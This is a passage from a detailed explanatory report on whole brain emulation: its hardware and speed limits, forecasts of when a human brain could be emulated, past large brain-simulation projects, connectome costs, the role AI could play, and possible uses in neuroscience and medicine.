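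Some large brain simulations already run in real time. In 2019, a Japanese team simulated a cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons slightly faster than real time, in 1-millisecond time steps. The cerebellum's wiring is unusually regular, which makes it easier to divide among processors than the long, uneven connections of the cortex.

### Could an emulation run millions of times faster?

An older argument is that emulations could think vastly faster than people because electronics is much faster than neurons. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times per second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles per second, ten million times as many. Signals in axons also travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, over two million times slower than light.

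Both comparisons are correct, but they describe single components. In a brain, every neuron is a separate cell, and all of them work at once. In the 20,000-chip design, millions of neurons and billions of synapses take turns on each chip, which uses up nearly all of the speed advantage. To keep more of that advantage, engineers would have to give each neuron and synapse its own circuit, with memory beside it.

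Neuromorphic chips are a step in this direction. They place memory close to small processors and generally do work only when spikes arrive. Intel's Hala Point system, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but 170 trillion synapses would require about 1,300. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that run about a thousand times faster than biology, but each of its current chips has only 512 neurons. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are also hard to adapt to event-driven hardware, because their state changes continuously.

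The time signals take to cross the machine would limit the speed of even ideal circuits. Light in an optical fibre takes half a microsecond to travel 100 metres. If a spike normally takes 1 millisecond to travel between two brain regions, a machine 100 metres across could speed this up at most 2,000-fold. A millionfold speed-up would leave one nanosecond for the same trip, in which light in a fibre travels about 20 centimetres. The machine would have to be about the size of a brain, and no existing technology comes close to storing and updating 170 trillion synapses in that space at that speed. Physics does not rule out speeds far above real time, but they would require new hardware rather than more of today's chips.

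Simpler models could reduce the hardware needed by more than faster chips would. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. That is 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs, and about 15 H100s could supply it in raw arithmetic. One way to approach this figure would be to train a compact neural network to imitate a working emulation, or to train separate networks to imitate single brain regions and then join the networks.

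Such a network might run much faster than a human brain. But it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and its designers would need examples of whatever they wanted it to imitate. A few seconds of speech or perception might be fairly easy to record from the emulation. To learn how a person's beliefs and memories change over a year, the network might need recordings of the full emulation living through that year, and each recording would take a year to make if the emulation ran in real time.

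## When could a human brain be emulated?

The main forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125. Schons gives the earliest date but calls it optimistic and says it could be 20 to 50 years too early. The latest date comes from a survey of neuroscientists by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, which used a stricter standard for what counts as an emulation.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute described a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". By October 2025, 173 people had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, and their combined estimate was November 2073.

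| Forecast | What it covers | Method | Date for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Any emulation for which electrical models of neurons are enough | Trends in computer prices | Before 2050 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | An emulation that behaves just like its original | Survey of neuroscientists | 2125 (10% chance by 2075, 90% by 2200) |
| Metaculus, 2025 | A human brain emulated "in full" | Pooled public predictions | 2073 (range 2042–2207) |
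| Schons, 2026 | A generic emulation, probably with some ability to learn | Interviews and technology trends | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Kind not specified | Summary of the 2025 report | "A few decades" |

### What the forecasts assume

The 2008 forecast was mainly about computers. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second an emulation would need at each level of detail, then extended past trends to find when $1 million would buy enough computing power. A model of every neuron's electrical behaviour needed 10²² operations per second. They expected this much computing power to be affordable in 2033 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2068 if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers. A budget of $1 billion brought the dates forward to 2022 and 2049.

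The faster trend did not hold. The Colossus cluster, which cost well over $1 billion, manages about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on this kind of work, less than a thousandth of the earlier estimate of what an emulation needs. But recent estimates are several hundred times lower, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom had named computing power and funding for large scanning facilities as the two most likely causes of delay. They also thought researchers could already attempt an invertebrate emulation in 2008, but eighteen years later nobody has produced a faithful one, mostly for lack of data.

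The survey covers a different kind of forecast. Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. About 12 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second responded, 312 people in all, and 230 of them finished the survey. The invitation mentioned only memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for emulation were overrepresented. Each person gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

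| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is approximate because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150, 2200 and "never". The definition was also demanding: the emulation's behaviour had to be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". That describes a personal emulation, and a frozen one would not qualify because it could not remember a conversation from the day before. Some respondents commented that the word "emulation" was ambiguous, so they may not all have applied the same standard.

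They were also unsure whether a preserved brain contains enough information. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that it would be theoretically possible to emulate an animal's brain, including its long-term memories, from a complete structural map of that brain and recordings of activity only from other members of its species. With recordings from the same animal's brain cells, the figure rose to 62 percent. Only about 10 percent of respondents thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that a human brain would ever be emulated.

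Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years with about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. A 50-year delay would push the first human emulation to the end of the century.

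He based these dates on conversations with more than 50 researchers and on technology trends. The Allen Institute gives the same three to eight years for small animals, but its forecast is not independent evidence. The institute was summarising the report that Schons led and an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote.

Researchers may not be able to record every neuron in a human brain by any of these dates. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data in the best neural recordings has grown about 100-fold since 2008. Even if the largest recordings today measure a million neurons 20 times a second, as Schons says, recording a whole human brain would require about 860,000 times more data. At the same rate of growth, researchers would reach that amount in the second half of the 2070s, but physical limits will probably stop them much sooner. Anyone building a human emulation in the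 2040s would therefore have to infer most neurons' activity, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project delivered

Earlier promises of a simulated human brain were not kept. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told a TED conference that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. According to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), he said he would send a hologram to talk to the audience if he succeeded.

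Blue Brain ran from 2005 to 2024 with Swiss government funding and employed more than 350 people. The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists over 280 papers, as well as models with 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. A mouse has about as many neurons, but software generated the shapes and connections of those in the models from partial data. The models are simulations of average mouse brain tissue and do not reproduce a specific brain, as the Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* acknowledges. The project never built the human brain that Markram promised.

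Markram also founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. He said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The project expected €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. When it ended in 2023, it had produced an atlas of about 200 brain regions, a model of one part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons, and EBRAINS, an online platform for brain data and simulation. The project also produced more than 3,000 publications, according to its own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*.

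Much of this work was useful. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes a 2024 review that found the project had significantly advanced neuroscience, though EBRAINS is the project's successor. But the project's 500 scientists did not produce a cellular simulation of the whole human brain in ten years.

Poor management was one reason. In 2014 Markram and two colleagues cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. Scientific American reported that an open letter criticising the project's science and organisation quickly gathered more than 800 signatures. The board removed Markram's three-person executive committee the following year. Critics also complained that the project never chose a short list of questions to answer, and its parts produced results that didn't fit together.

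Better management would not have solved the lack of data. Mineault (2026) argues in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* that the project focused on computing when many of the tools for measuring the details it was meant to simulate did not exist. Its leaders had no plan to make those measurements themselves. Many neuroscientists doubted the project before it received any EU money. Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* that one of them called the proposal "crap" at a meeting in Bern.

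Mineault contrasts this with the Allen Institute, which set out in the same period to catalogue the brain's cell types and connections. It had a detailed plan, a budget and a large team, and it delivered the datasets it had proposed. Current plans for fly and zebrafish emulations resemble the Allen Institute's plan because they begin with measurements researchers already know how to make. Plans for a human emulation, like Markram's, still depend on data or methods of inference that don't exist.

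Eon Systems, which made the virtual fly, plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's March 2026 article *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A US government programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Unless Eon can map a whole mouse brain far sooner, it will have to guess most of the wiring, as Blue Brain did.

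### The price per neuron

A wiring map is only one part of an emulation, but its price is easier to track than progress on the other parts. If a connectome is to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron must be:

Mouse: $1 billion ÷ 70 million neurons ≈ $14

Human brain: $1 billion ÷ 86 billion neurons ≈ $0.012

Schons rounds these targets to $10 and 1 cent. The price has fallen from about $16,500 to about $100 in almost forty years, or about tenfold every 17 years. If the trend continued, it would reach $10 in the early 2040s and 1 cent in the early 2090s. The starting price is higher for mammals, because proofreading alone has cost about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Starting from $1,000 would delay both dates by 17 years.

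Prices can also fall suddenly. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement in proofreading speed holds across a whole brain, it would equal more than thirty years of progress at the trend rate. This is the best reason to think a mouse connectome could be completed in the 2030s.

A human connectome also needs much cheaper imaging. Electron microscopy of a whole human brain would cost about $100 billion, or more than $1 per neuron, even if software did all the tracing for free. The hope is that $4 billion of expansion microscopes could image it instead, at about 5 cents per neuron.

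A funder might pay more than 1 cent per neuron. With $30 billion, for example, it could pay 35 cents. But Schons budgets tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation, and he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost $100 billion at current equipment prices. His forecast therefore makes sense only if imaging becomes several times cheaper. The budget would also have to cover recordings from living brains, tests in animals and experiments on how synapses change, which might cost from $100 million to $10 billion.

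Current funding is far below that level. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts spending on brain emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, a $30 billion project would take a thousand years to fund. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

Estimates of total neuroscience funding depend on what they include. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that basic neuroscience has received about $0.5 billion a year worldwide over the past two decades. That figure must rest on a narrow definition, because the annual budget of the US government's BRAIN Initiative alone had grown to $680 million by 2023. It then fell to $321 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*.

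New funding for brain models may not help emulation much, because scanners outside the skull can't show individual neurons or synapses. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a privately funded project to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the goal as a digital twin of the human brain.

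### How much could AI shorten the wait?

Most forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to arrive well before a human emulation. In July 2026, Metaculus users predicted the first general AI system for November 2030, about 43 years before their date for emulation. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), they gave emulation a 1 percent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. If AGI does come first, AI could do much of the remaining work on emulation.

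AI helps most with the steps that already happen on computers. It has greatly reduced the labour of tracing neurons, and software can now automatically adjust a brain model's parameters to fit recordings. As of late 2026, the best AI agents can often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they could write much of the code for aligning images, fitting models and running simulations. They could also help design experiments. For example, if two models of a worm's brain fit all the existing data, an AI could work out which neuron to stimulate to tell the models apart.

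Laboratory work is harder to speed up. To expand a human brain, technicians would have to cut it into about 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes. The memo estimates that each cube would need four to five days of chemical treatment and imaging, including about an hour and a half of handling. More money would shorten the whole scan, because a large laboratory could process thousands of cubes at once, but the gels would still take hours to set and swell. A one-year scan would also need 16,000 microscopes, and manufacturers currently make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year.

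Experiments on living cells and animals add delays, such as the months cultured neurons take to mature. Because researchers can scan a person's brain only once, they would first need to scan and emulate at least one mouse brain, and probably several, to find out whether they were collecting the right information.

The memo concludes that a human emulation would take at least about a year after AGI arrives. The shortest version takes about six months:

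1. Researchers work out the rules by which neurons respond and change.
2. They test the rules, and the scanning method, on mice.
3. They scan a human brain and build the emulation.

Each step depends on the one before, so the steps can overlap only a little. The six-month figure is best read as a minimum, because it assumes that superintelligent AI removes every delay that isn't physical, that everything works the first time, and that someone spends about $10 billion on equipment. The memo gives over a year as a more realistic figure and adds that cautious builders might also want to test the method on monkeys.

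Even a year may be too short for an emulation that learns. If it runs at about the speed of a living brain, its builders would need a year to check that its memory and personality stay stable for a year. Running a thousand copies at once would show how often they fail but would not shorten the test. Builders who wanted only a few minutes of realistic behaviour could skip it.

Schons doubts that AI will bring his dates forward much. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but there are dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue. Suppose a human emulation would take 22 years with today's AI, including ten years of laboratory work that can't go any faster. If AI did everything else instantly, it would still take ten years. He also points out that much of the necessary skill comes from years of laboratory practice, and that new discoveries could make the task harder,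 for example by showing that an emulation needs measurements of hundreds of different molecules rather than a few.

AI could still shorten the laboratory work. It could design better experiments, so that researchers would need fewer of them, and robots could handle tissue day and night. A model trained on mouse data could predict a neuron's behaviour from its molecules in many cases where recording from human neurons is impossible. But researchers would have to collect the mouse data first, and they would still need to check the predictions on human cells.

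Few forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* expected AI to make emulation arrive quickly. In December 2024, the 49 forecasters gave it a 1.5 percent chance, with a range of 0.1 to 30 percent. "Mind uploading" usually means a personal emulation, which is harder than a generic one. Someone would also have to be willing to pay for an emulation, even though AGI might already do the work that people once hoped emulations would do.

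A human emulation before 2050 looks unlikely without AI far better than today's. It would require every stage of Schons's optimistic plan to succeed and funding to rise enormously. With superintelligent AI and a determined funder, a generic emulation could follow within a few years, but a personal one that learns normally would take longer to build and test.

Work on small animals will test these forecasts sooner. Schons's estimate implies an accurate fly or zebrafish emulation between 2029 and 2034. His mouse and human dates are conditional on that success, so if 2034 passes without one, those dates should be pushed later.

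## What could neuroscientists learn from an emulated brain?

Neuroscientists could read, change and rewind every part of an accurate emulation, which would let them do experiments that are impossible on a living brain. They could find out which neurons a behaviour or a memory depends on. Explaining how those neurons produce it is harder, and even a perfect copy wouldn't automatically provide the explanation. Neuroscientists can already do a few of these experiments on models of small parts of the brain.

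### Experiments that living tissue doesn't allow

The best microscopes can follow about a million neurons near the surface of a living mouse's brain. An emulation has to calculate the state of every neuron to run, so researchers could record any of them. They could silence a cell by blocking its spikes in the program, without surgery or added genes. The Allen Institute expects such virtual experiments to replace some work on real brain tissue, which is expensive and hard to get.

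Researchers could also save the emulation's entire state, about 3 petabytes of data, and return to it later. They can't return a mouse to its state before it learned something, so they have to compare it with a different mouse.

Researchers could make a nearly perfect comparison by running an emulation twice from the same saved state, changing something in only one run. An emulation's noise comes from a random number generator, so they could replay the same random numbers in both runs, and every difference between the runs would result from the change. Most of those differences would be unimportant, though. Brain activity is chaotic, so silencing one irrelevant neuron would eventually alter spikes all over the brain. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with many sets of random numbers and look for effects that recur.

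### Finding the cells behind a memory

Suppose researchers want to know which cells hold a new memory, and they have an emulation that can learn. They could proceed as follows:

1. Save the emulation's state, then tell it that the code for a door is 4172. An hour later, check that it remembers the code and save its state again.
2. Return to the first state and rerun the hour without mentioning the code. Synapses that change in the same way in both runs probably have nothing to do with the code. Suppose this leaves 10,000 neurons whose synapses changed only when the emulation heard it.
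3. Return to the later state, reset some of those neurons' synapses to their earlier strengths, and ask for the code. If the emulation has forgotten it, the memory depended on at least some of those changes.
4. Check that the emulation can still repeat a number it has just heard and recall other facts. If it can't, the reset has damaged hearing, speech or memory in general.
5. Return to the first state, in which the emulation has never heard the code, and copy in only the synapse changes that seemed to matter. If it answers "4172", those changes are enough to hold the memory.

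Resetting synapses is a cleaner test than silencing whole neurons, because silencing a neuron also removes everything else it does. Experimenters cannot do the fifth step in living tissue.

The third step is harder than it looks. If two groups of neurons each store the code, resetting either group has no effect, so a researcher who tested one group at a time would conclude that neither matters. Even testing every element in turn can mislead because, as *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) points out, disturbing one place can change activity in distant places with no direct connection to it.

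Testing combinations of neurons would avoid some of these mistakes, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million pairs. If each test takes a minute and the hardware costs $75,000 an hour, testing each neuron alone would cost $12.5 million and testing every pair would cost over $60 billion. Researchers would still need good guesses about which combinations to test.

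### Digital twins of the mouse visual cortex

The most advanced partial model of a mammal's brain activity is a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) compares it to a flight simulator. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice as they watched videos with their heads held still above a treadmill. The twin is an artificial neural network that predicts each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed.

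The team trained the core, the largest part of the network, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the parts that differ between animals. They scored the twin by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the best correlation any model could achieve with such noisy neurons. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the median neuron scored above 0.65, where 1 is perfect. A network trained on only one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well.

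The team then compared the twin with living neurons on patterns that the twin had never been shown. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle. The team measured this preference in about 30,000 neurons from three mice and repeated the measurements on the twin. The two preferred angles differed by a median of 4 degrees for the 11 percent of neurons that were most selective in the twin, and by 7 degrees for a larger group, 43 percent of the neurons. At least for neurons with clear preferences, a laboratory could therefore take these measurements on a twin and save its limited recording time for other experiments.

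Wang and colleagues also made a twin of a mouse, and researchers later sliced and mapped a cubic millimetre of the animal's visual cortex. The mouse is dead, but researchers can still show its twin new images. The twin, which was trained without anatomical data, represents each neuron's visual responses with 512 numbers. A simple program used only these numbers to identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to, and it was right 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for guessing. In a companion study, the same numbers helped predict which neurons connect to each other, even after allowing for how close their branches are.

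The twin is still a simulation rather than an emulation. Its core consists of standard video-processing components, and the modelled neurons are its outputs, with no connections between them. Silencing one would leave the others unchanged, whereas silencing a real neuron can change the activity of the neurons it connects to, so researchers could not use this twin for an experiment like the one with the door code.

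*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) uses the fast Fourier transform, a quick method of splitting a signal into its frequencies, to illustrate the difference between matching a system's answers and knowing how it produces them. A slower method gives the same answers through different steps, so a model that matches only the answers can't show which method a system uses.

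Some researchers simplify their models. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) describes two-layer networks that predict the responses of neurons in mice and monkeys. Small networks are easier to inspect than large ones, so they may better explain what a neuron computes, even though they contain less of the biology.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Stanford's project, which launched on 2 November 2026, will train a predictive model on about 140 hours of brain scans from each volunteer. A powerful MRI scanner shows where activity occurs but tracks it too slowly, so the team also needs a helmet of magnetic sensors, which tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it poorly (Chan 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

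The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned sets of experiments. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The institute's boldest hypothesis is that a model required to match two kinds of brain scan, as well as people's behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either scan does. The institute hopes this detail will rival that of recordings made inside the skull.

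The model could match the MRI scans and still be wrong about finer patterns of neural activity. The scans resolve about a millimetre, so each point covers thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of activity among them would produce the same scan. The team plans to test the model on conditions absent from the training data and on other laboratories' data, but only recordings from inside the brain could confirm those finer patterns.

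Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, also wants to use the model to find where to intervene in a diseased brain to make its state healthy. A model that predicts activity well could still identify the wrong place, because one region's activity can predict another's even if stimulating the first would not change the second.

The Transmitter reported at the launch that questions remained about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. Stanford has not disclosed how much its donors are giving. On 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit volunteers.

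The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes several other teams, including ones at Meta and Neuralink, that are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Bing Wen Brunton, who helped build the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault debated both questions in *The Journal of Neuroscience*.

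### Does building a brain mean understanding it?

A team could emulate a brain without knowing how the whole works, though supporters of emulation often expect understanding to follow from building. Schons quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Taken literally, this means that understanding a thing requires being able to create it, which doesn't imply that everyone who creates a thing understands it.

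In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much neuroscience's usual methods reveal about a machine that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the early Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, much as connectomics does for neurons. The resulting model reproduced the state of every transistor and could run the original games, so it was an emulation of the chip. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

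To imitate brain damage, they jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 1,565 had no effect on any. Another 186 stopped only one game. These do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as helping to add numbers, though a neuroscientist might mistakenly call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". An earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), makes a similar point. In it, a neuropsychologist who studies computers damaged by a hammer learns that the video card is necessary for a picture, but not how the computer works.

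Jonas and Kording's other methods also found real patterns without explaining the chip:

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with screen brightness | Some seemed to respond to brightness | Those examined have no direct role in setting it |
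| Averaging activity over each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's activity to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed other influences that engineers know exist |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip uses these signals to compute |

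An engineering student would say that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. None of the methods produced this description, even with a complete wiring diagram and a recording of every transistor.

Brains are noisier than processors, do far more things at once, and were not designed by engineers. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain. A more serious limitation of their study is that they applied the methods in a fairly simple way to a chip running complicated games. They say the damage experiments would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Better methods may exist by the time anyone emulates a brain, though Mineault wrote in 2026 that most of neuroscience's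 analysis tools still resembled those of 2014.

### What perfect access adds

Complete access makes theories much easier to test. Jonas and Kording argue that a correct idea about the chip's structure would be reasonably easy to check. For example, a researcher who suspected that one group of transistors adds two eight-bit numbers could feed it all 65,536 possible pairs and see whether it always gives the right sum.

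Researchers could disconnect one region of an emulated brain from the rest, send it chosen patterns of spikes, and compare its output with what a theory predicts. To do this in living tissue, they would have to cut out a slice, which has drawbacks for studying plasticity.

Even with an emulated brain to study, someone would still have to think of the right theory of how it works. The number of possible theories is enormous, and rejecting a thousand wrong ones might not bring researchers much closer to the right one. AI could propose and test far more theories than people can, but full access to a system is not enough to understand it. Researchers can read and change every number in an artificial neural network, yet they still understand large networks only in part. The same problem could make it hard to improve an emulated mind deliberately.

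### What an emulation would leave open

If an emulation behaved correctly, neuroscientists would know that the biological details in it were sufficient for that behaviour, but not which ones were necessary. Removing a detail would show only whether it matters for a particular test. For example, a process might be unnecessary for remembering a door code for an hour but essential for remembering it for a year.

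Neuroscientists couldn't use an emulation to test anything its builders had left out, and an omission could also produce convincing but false results. For example, if an emulation lacked neuropeptides, silencing a neuron that signals through them might have little effect, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the neuron was unimportant.

The builders would also have to choose how much randomness to include. A neuroscientist at the Blue Brain Project told a writer for Scientific American that "we can never know what's the right kind of variability". If researchers used an emulation to study why people respond differently to the same question on different days, their results would partly reflect how much randomness the builders chose.

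Findings from one emulation might not hold for other people. A thousand copies of a personal emulation would provide evidence about only one brain, and another person might store the door code in different cells. A generic emulation that averages several working brains may not work like any of them. Suppose a neuron's response equals the strength of its synapses multiplied by how excitable it is. One person has values of 2 and 0.5, and another has 0.5 and 2, so both responses equal 1. A model that averaged each value would have 1.25 for both, and its response would be about 1.56.

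Researchers would therefore need to check important findings in living brains, as they did with the fly model's predictions. For a personal emulation of a human, they couldn't run new tests on the original brain, because the scan would have destroyed it. They would have to rely on recordings made before the scan, or on tests on other people, such as patients who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons.

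## What could medicine do with an emulated brain?

An emulated brain would be most useful to medicine for testing drugs that affect mood or thought and for investigating the causes of psychiatric illness. Surgeons and engineers usually need to answer a narrower question, such as where to cut or stimulate in one patient's brain, and much simpler models can already suggest answers. The most advanced of these models, for epilepsy surgery, is in a trial whose results had not been published by early December 2026. With known scanning methods, a personal emulation could not help treat the person it came from, because the scan would have killed them.

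### Testing a drug

The Allen Institute expects that a fully working brain simulation would let researchers test how effective and safe new drugs are. Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, asks whether a simulated brain could take an antidepressant, get drunk on virtual wine or wake up with virtual caffeine. The models he discusses could do none of these because their neurons add up inputs and fire but have no receptors for a drug to act on.

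Caffeine's effects depend on chemistry that such models lack. Caffeine keeps people alert by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes many neurons less active. To reproduce this, an emulation would need the receptors, the adenosine and the process that makes it accumulate. The most common antidepressants block a protein that removes serotonin from synapses, so an emulation would need more than a full set of receptors to reproduce their effects.

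A modeller could take a shortcut and represent a glass of wine by making every inhibitory synapse 20 percent stronger. The emulation might then slur its words, but only because the modeller put the drug's effect in by hand. For a new compound, someone would first have to measure what it does to neurons. Laboratories can do part of this on cells in a dish, starting with how many of a cell's receptors the drug occupies. In the simplest case:

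fraction occupied = C / (C + K)

Suppose a drug relieves a symptom through one type of receptor and causes confusion through another. It occupies half of the first type at a concentration of 10 and half of the second at 90. At a concentration of 30, it occupies 75 percent of the first type and 25 percent of the second. Tripling the dose raises occupancy of the first type only to 90 percent but doubles occupancy of the second to 50 percent.

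To predict how each dose affects a person's thinking, an emulation would also need to include which neurons carry each receptor and how many each neuron has. Its builders would have to label the receptors during the scan or infer them from each neuron's type. If they succeeded, the emulation could predict whether acting on a particular receptor makes a person less depressed, which experiments in a dish can't do.

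Slow-acting drugs are harder to test. An antidepressant raises serotonin within hours but usually takes weeks to improve mood, probably because the brain has to adapt. An emulation with frozen weights could show the immediate effect but not the adaptation. An emulation that learns would have to run for the whole treatment, perhaps six weeks at about the speed of a living brain. At the earlier estimate of $75,000 an hour for hardware, that would cost about $76 million, not counting the extra cost of simulating plasticity. A trial with 100 treated and 100 untreated emulations would cost about $15 billion, far more than a trial in people.

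Researchers could save money by starting the treated and untreated runs of an emulation from the same saved state. This would remove most of the chance differences that force ordinary trials to be large. But many patients don't improve on the first antidepressant they try, and to find out why, researchers would need to scan and emulate many different people.

Many side effects also begin outside the brain. An emulation might reveal that a drug causes insomnia or poor memory, but not that it damages the liver or disturbs the heartbeat. Antidepressants often cause nausea partly because the gut contains serotonin receptors too. The body also determines how much of a swallowed drug reaches the brain, and for how long. Pharmacologists already have simpler models of this process, which could supply the value of C at each moment. Testing a drug's safety with an emulation, as the Allen Institute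 hopes, therefore requires a model of the rest of the body or separate tests of the other organs.

### Studying Alzheimer's disease and psychiatric illness

Researchers already use coarse models to test ideas about brain diseases. Wang, Triebkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual brain twins*, describe a general model that divides the brain into regions and gives each one a level of activity, ψ. In its simpler form, the activity of region i changes according to:

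dψᵢ/dt = L(ψᵢ) + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ ηᵢⱼ S(ψⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ)) + noise

L describes how the region would behave by itself. The sum adds the signals from every other region j. Gᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between the two regions, estimated from an MRI scan, and τᵢⱼ is the signal's delay. S converts a region's activity into its output, and ηᵢⱼ represents any change that disease makes to the connection. To model a disease, researchers change the part of the equation that they think the disease affects:

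| Condition | What changes in the model | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | Excitability of each region, in L | Seizures start in overexcitable tissue |
| Alzheimer's disease | Activity of each region, in L | Build-up of the proteins amyloid and tau disturbs nearby neurons |
| Multiple sclerosis | Delays, τ | Damage to nerve fibres' insulation slows signals |
| Parkinson's disease | Particular connections, η | Loss of dopamine alters communication |
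| Schizophrenia | Particular connections, η, and the balance of excitation and inhibition, in L | Neuromodulators and inhibition both work abnormally |

The approach has had some success with ageing. When the Marseille team behind this work weakened the connections between the two hemispheres in models of younger people's brains, the simulated activity became more like older people's. The result supports the idea that weakening of these connections contributes to mental decline, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

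With a coarse model, researchers can test only the causes they already suspect. An emulation of someone with schizophrenia might contain the cause even if nobody knew what it was, provided the scan captured the right details. Researchers could then change one feature at a time and see whether the emulation's symptoms improved. They could also ask it how it felt, which matters because doctors diagnose most psychiatric illnesses from what patients say and do. But people's brains also differ in many ways unrelated to illness, so researchers would need to compare many emulations to find the relevant differences.

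To study how losing particular neurons and synapses affects memory in Alzheimer's disease, researchers could delete them from an emulation that learns. Studying why the brain loses them would require a model that simulates, over many years, how amyloid and tau accumulate, how the brain's immune cells react and how neurons die. An emulation of electrical activity alone would include none of these processes.

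A model of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which the Allen Institute also hopes to study, would need to include the spinal cord as well as the brain, because the disease kills motor neurons in both. A model of addiction would need to include dopamine and learning, because people become addicted through repeated experience.

### Planning epilepsy surgery

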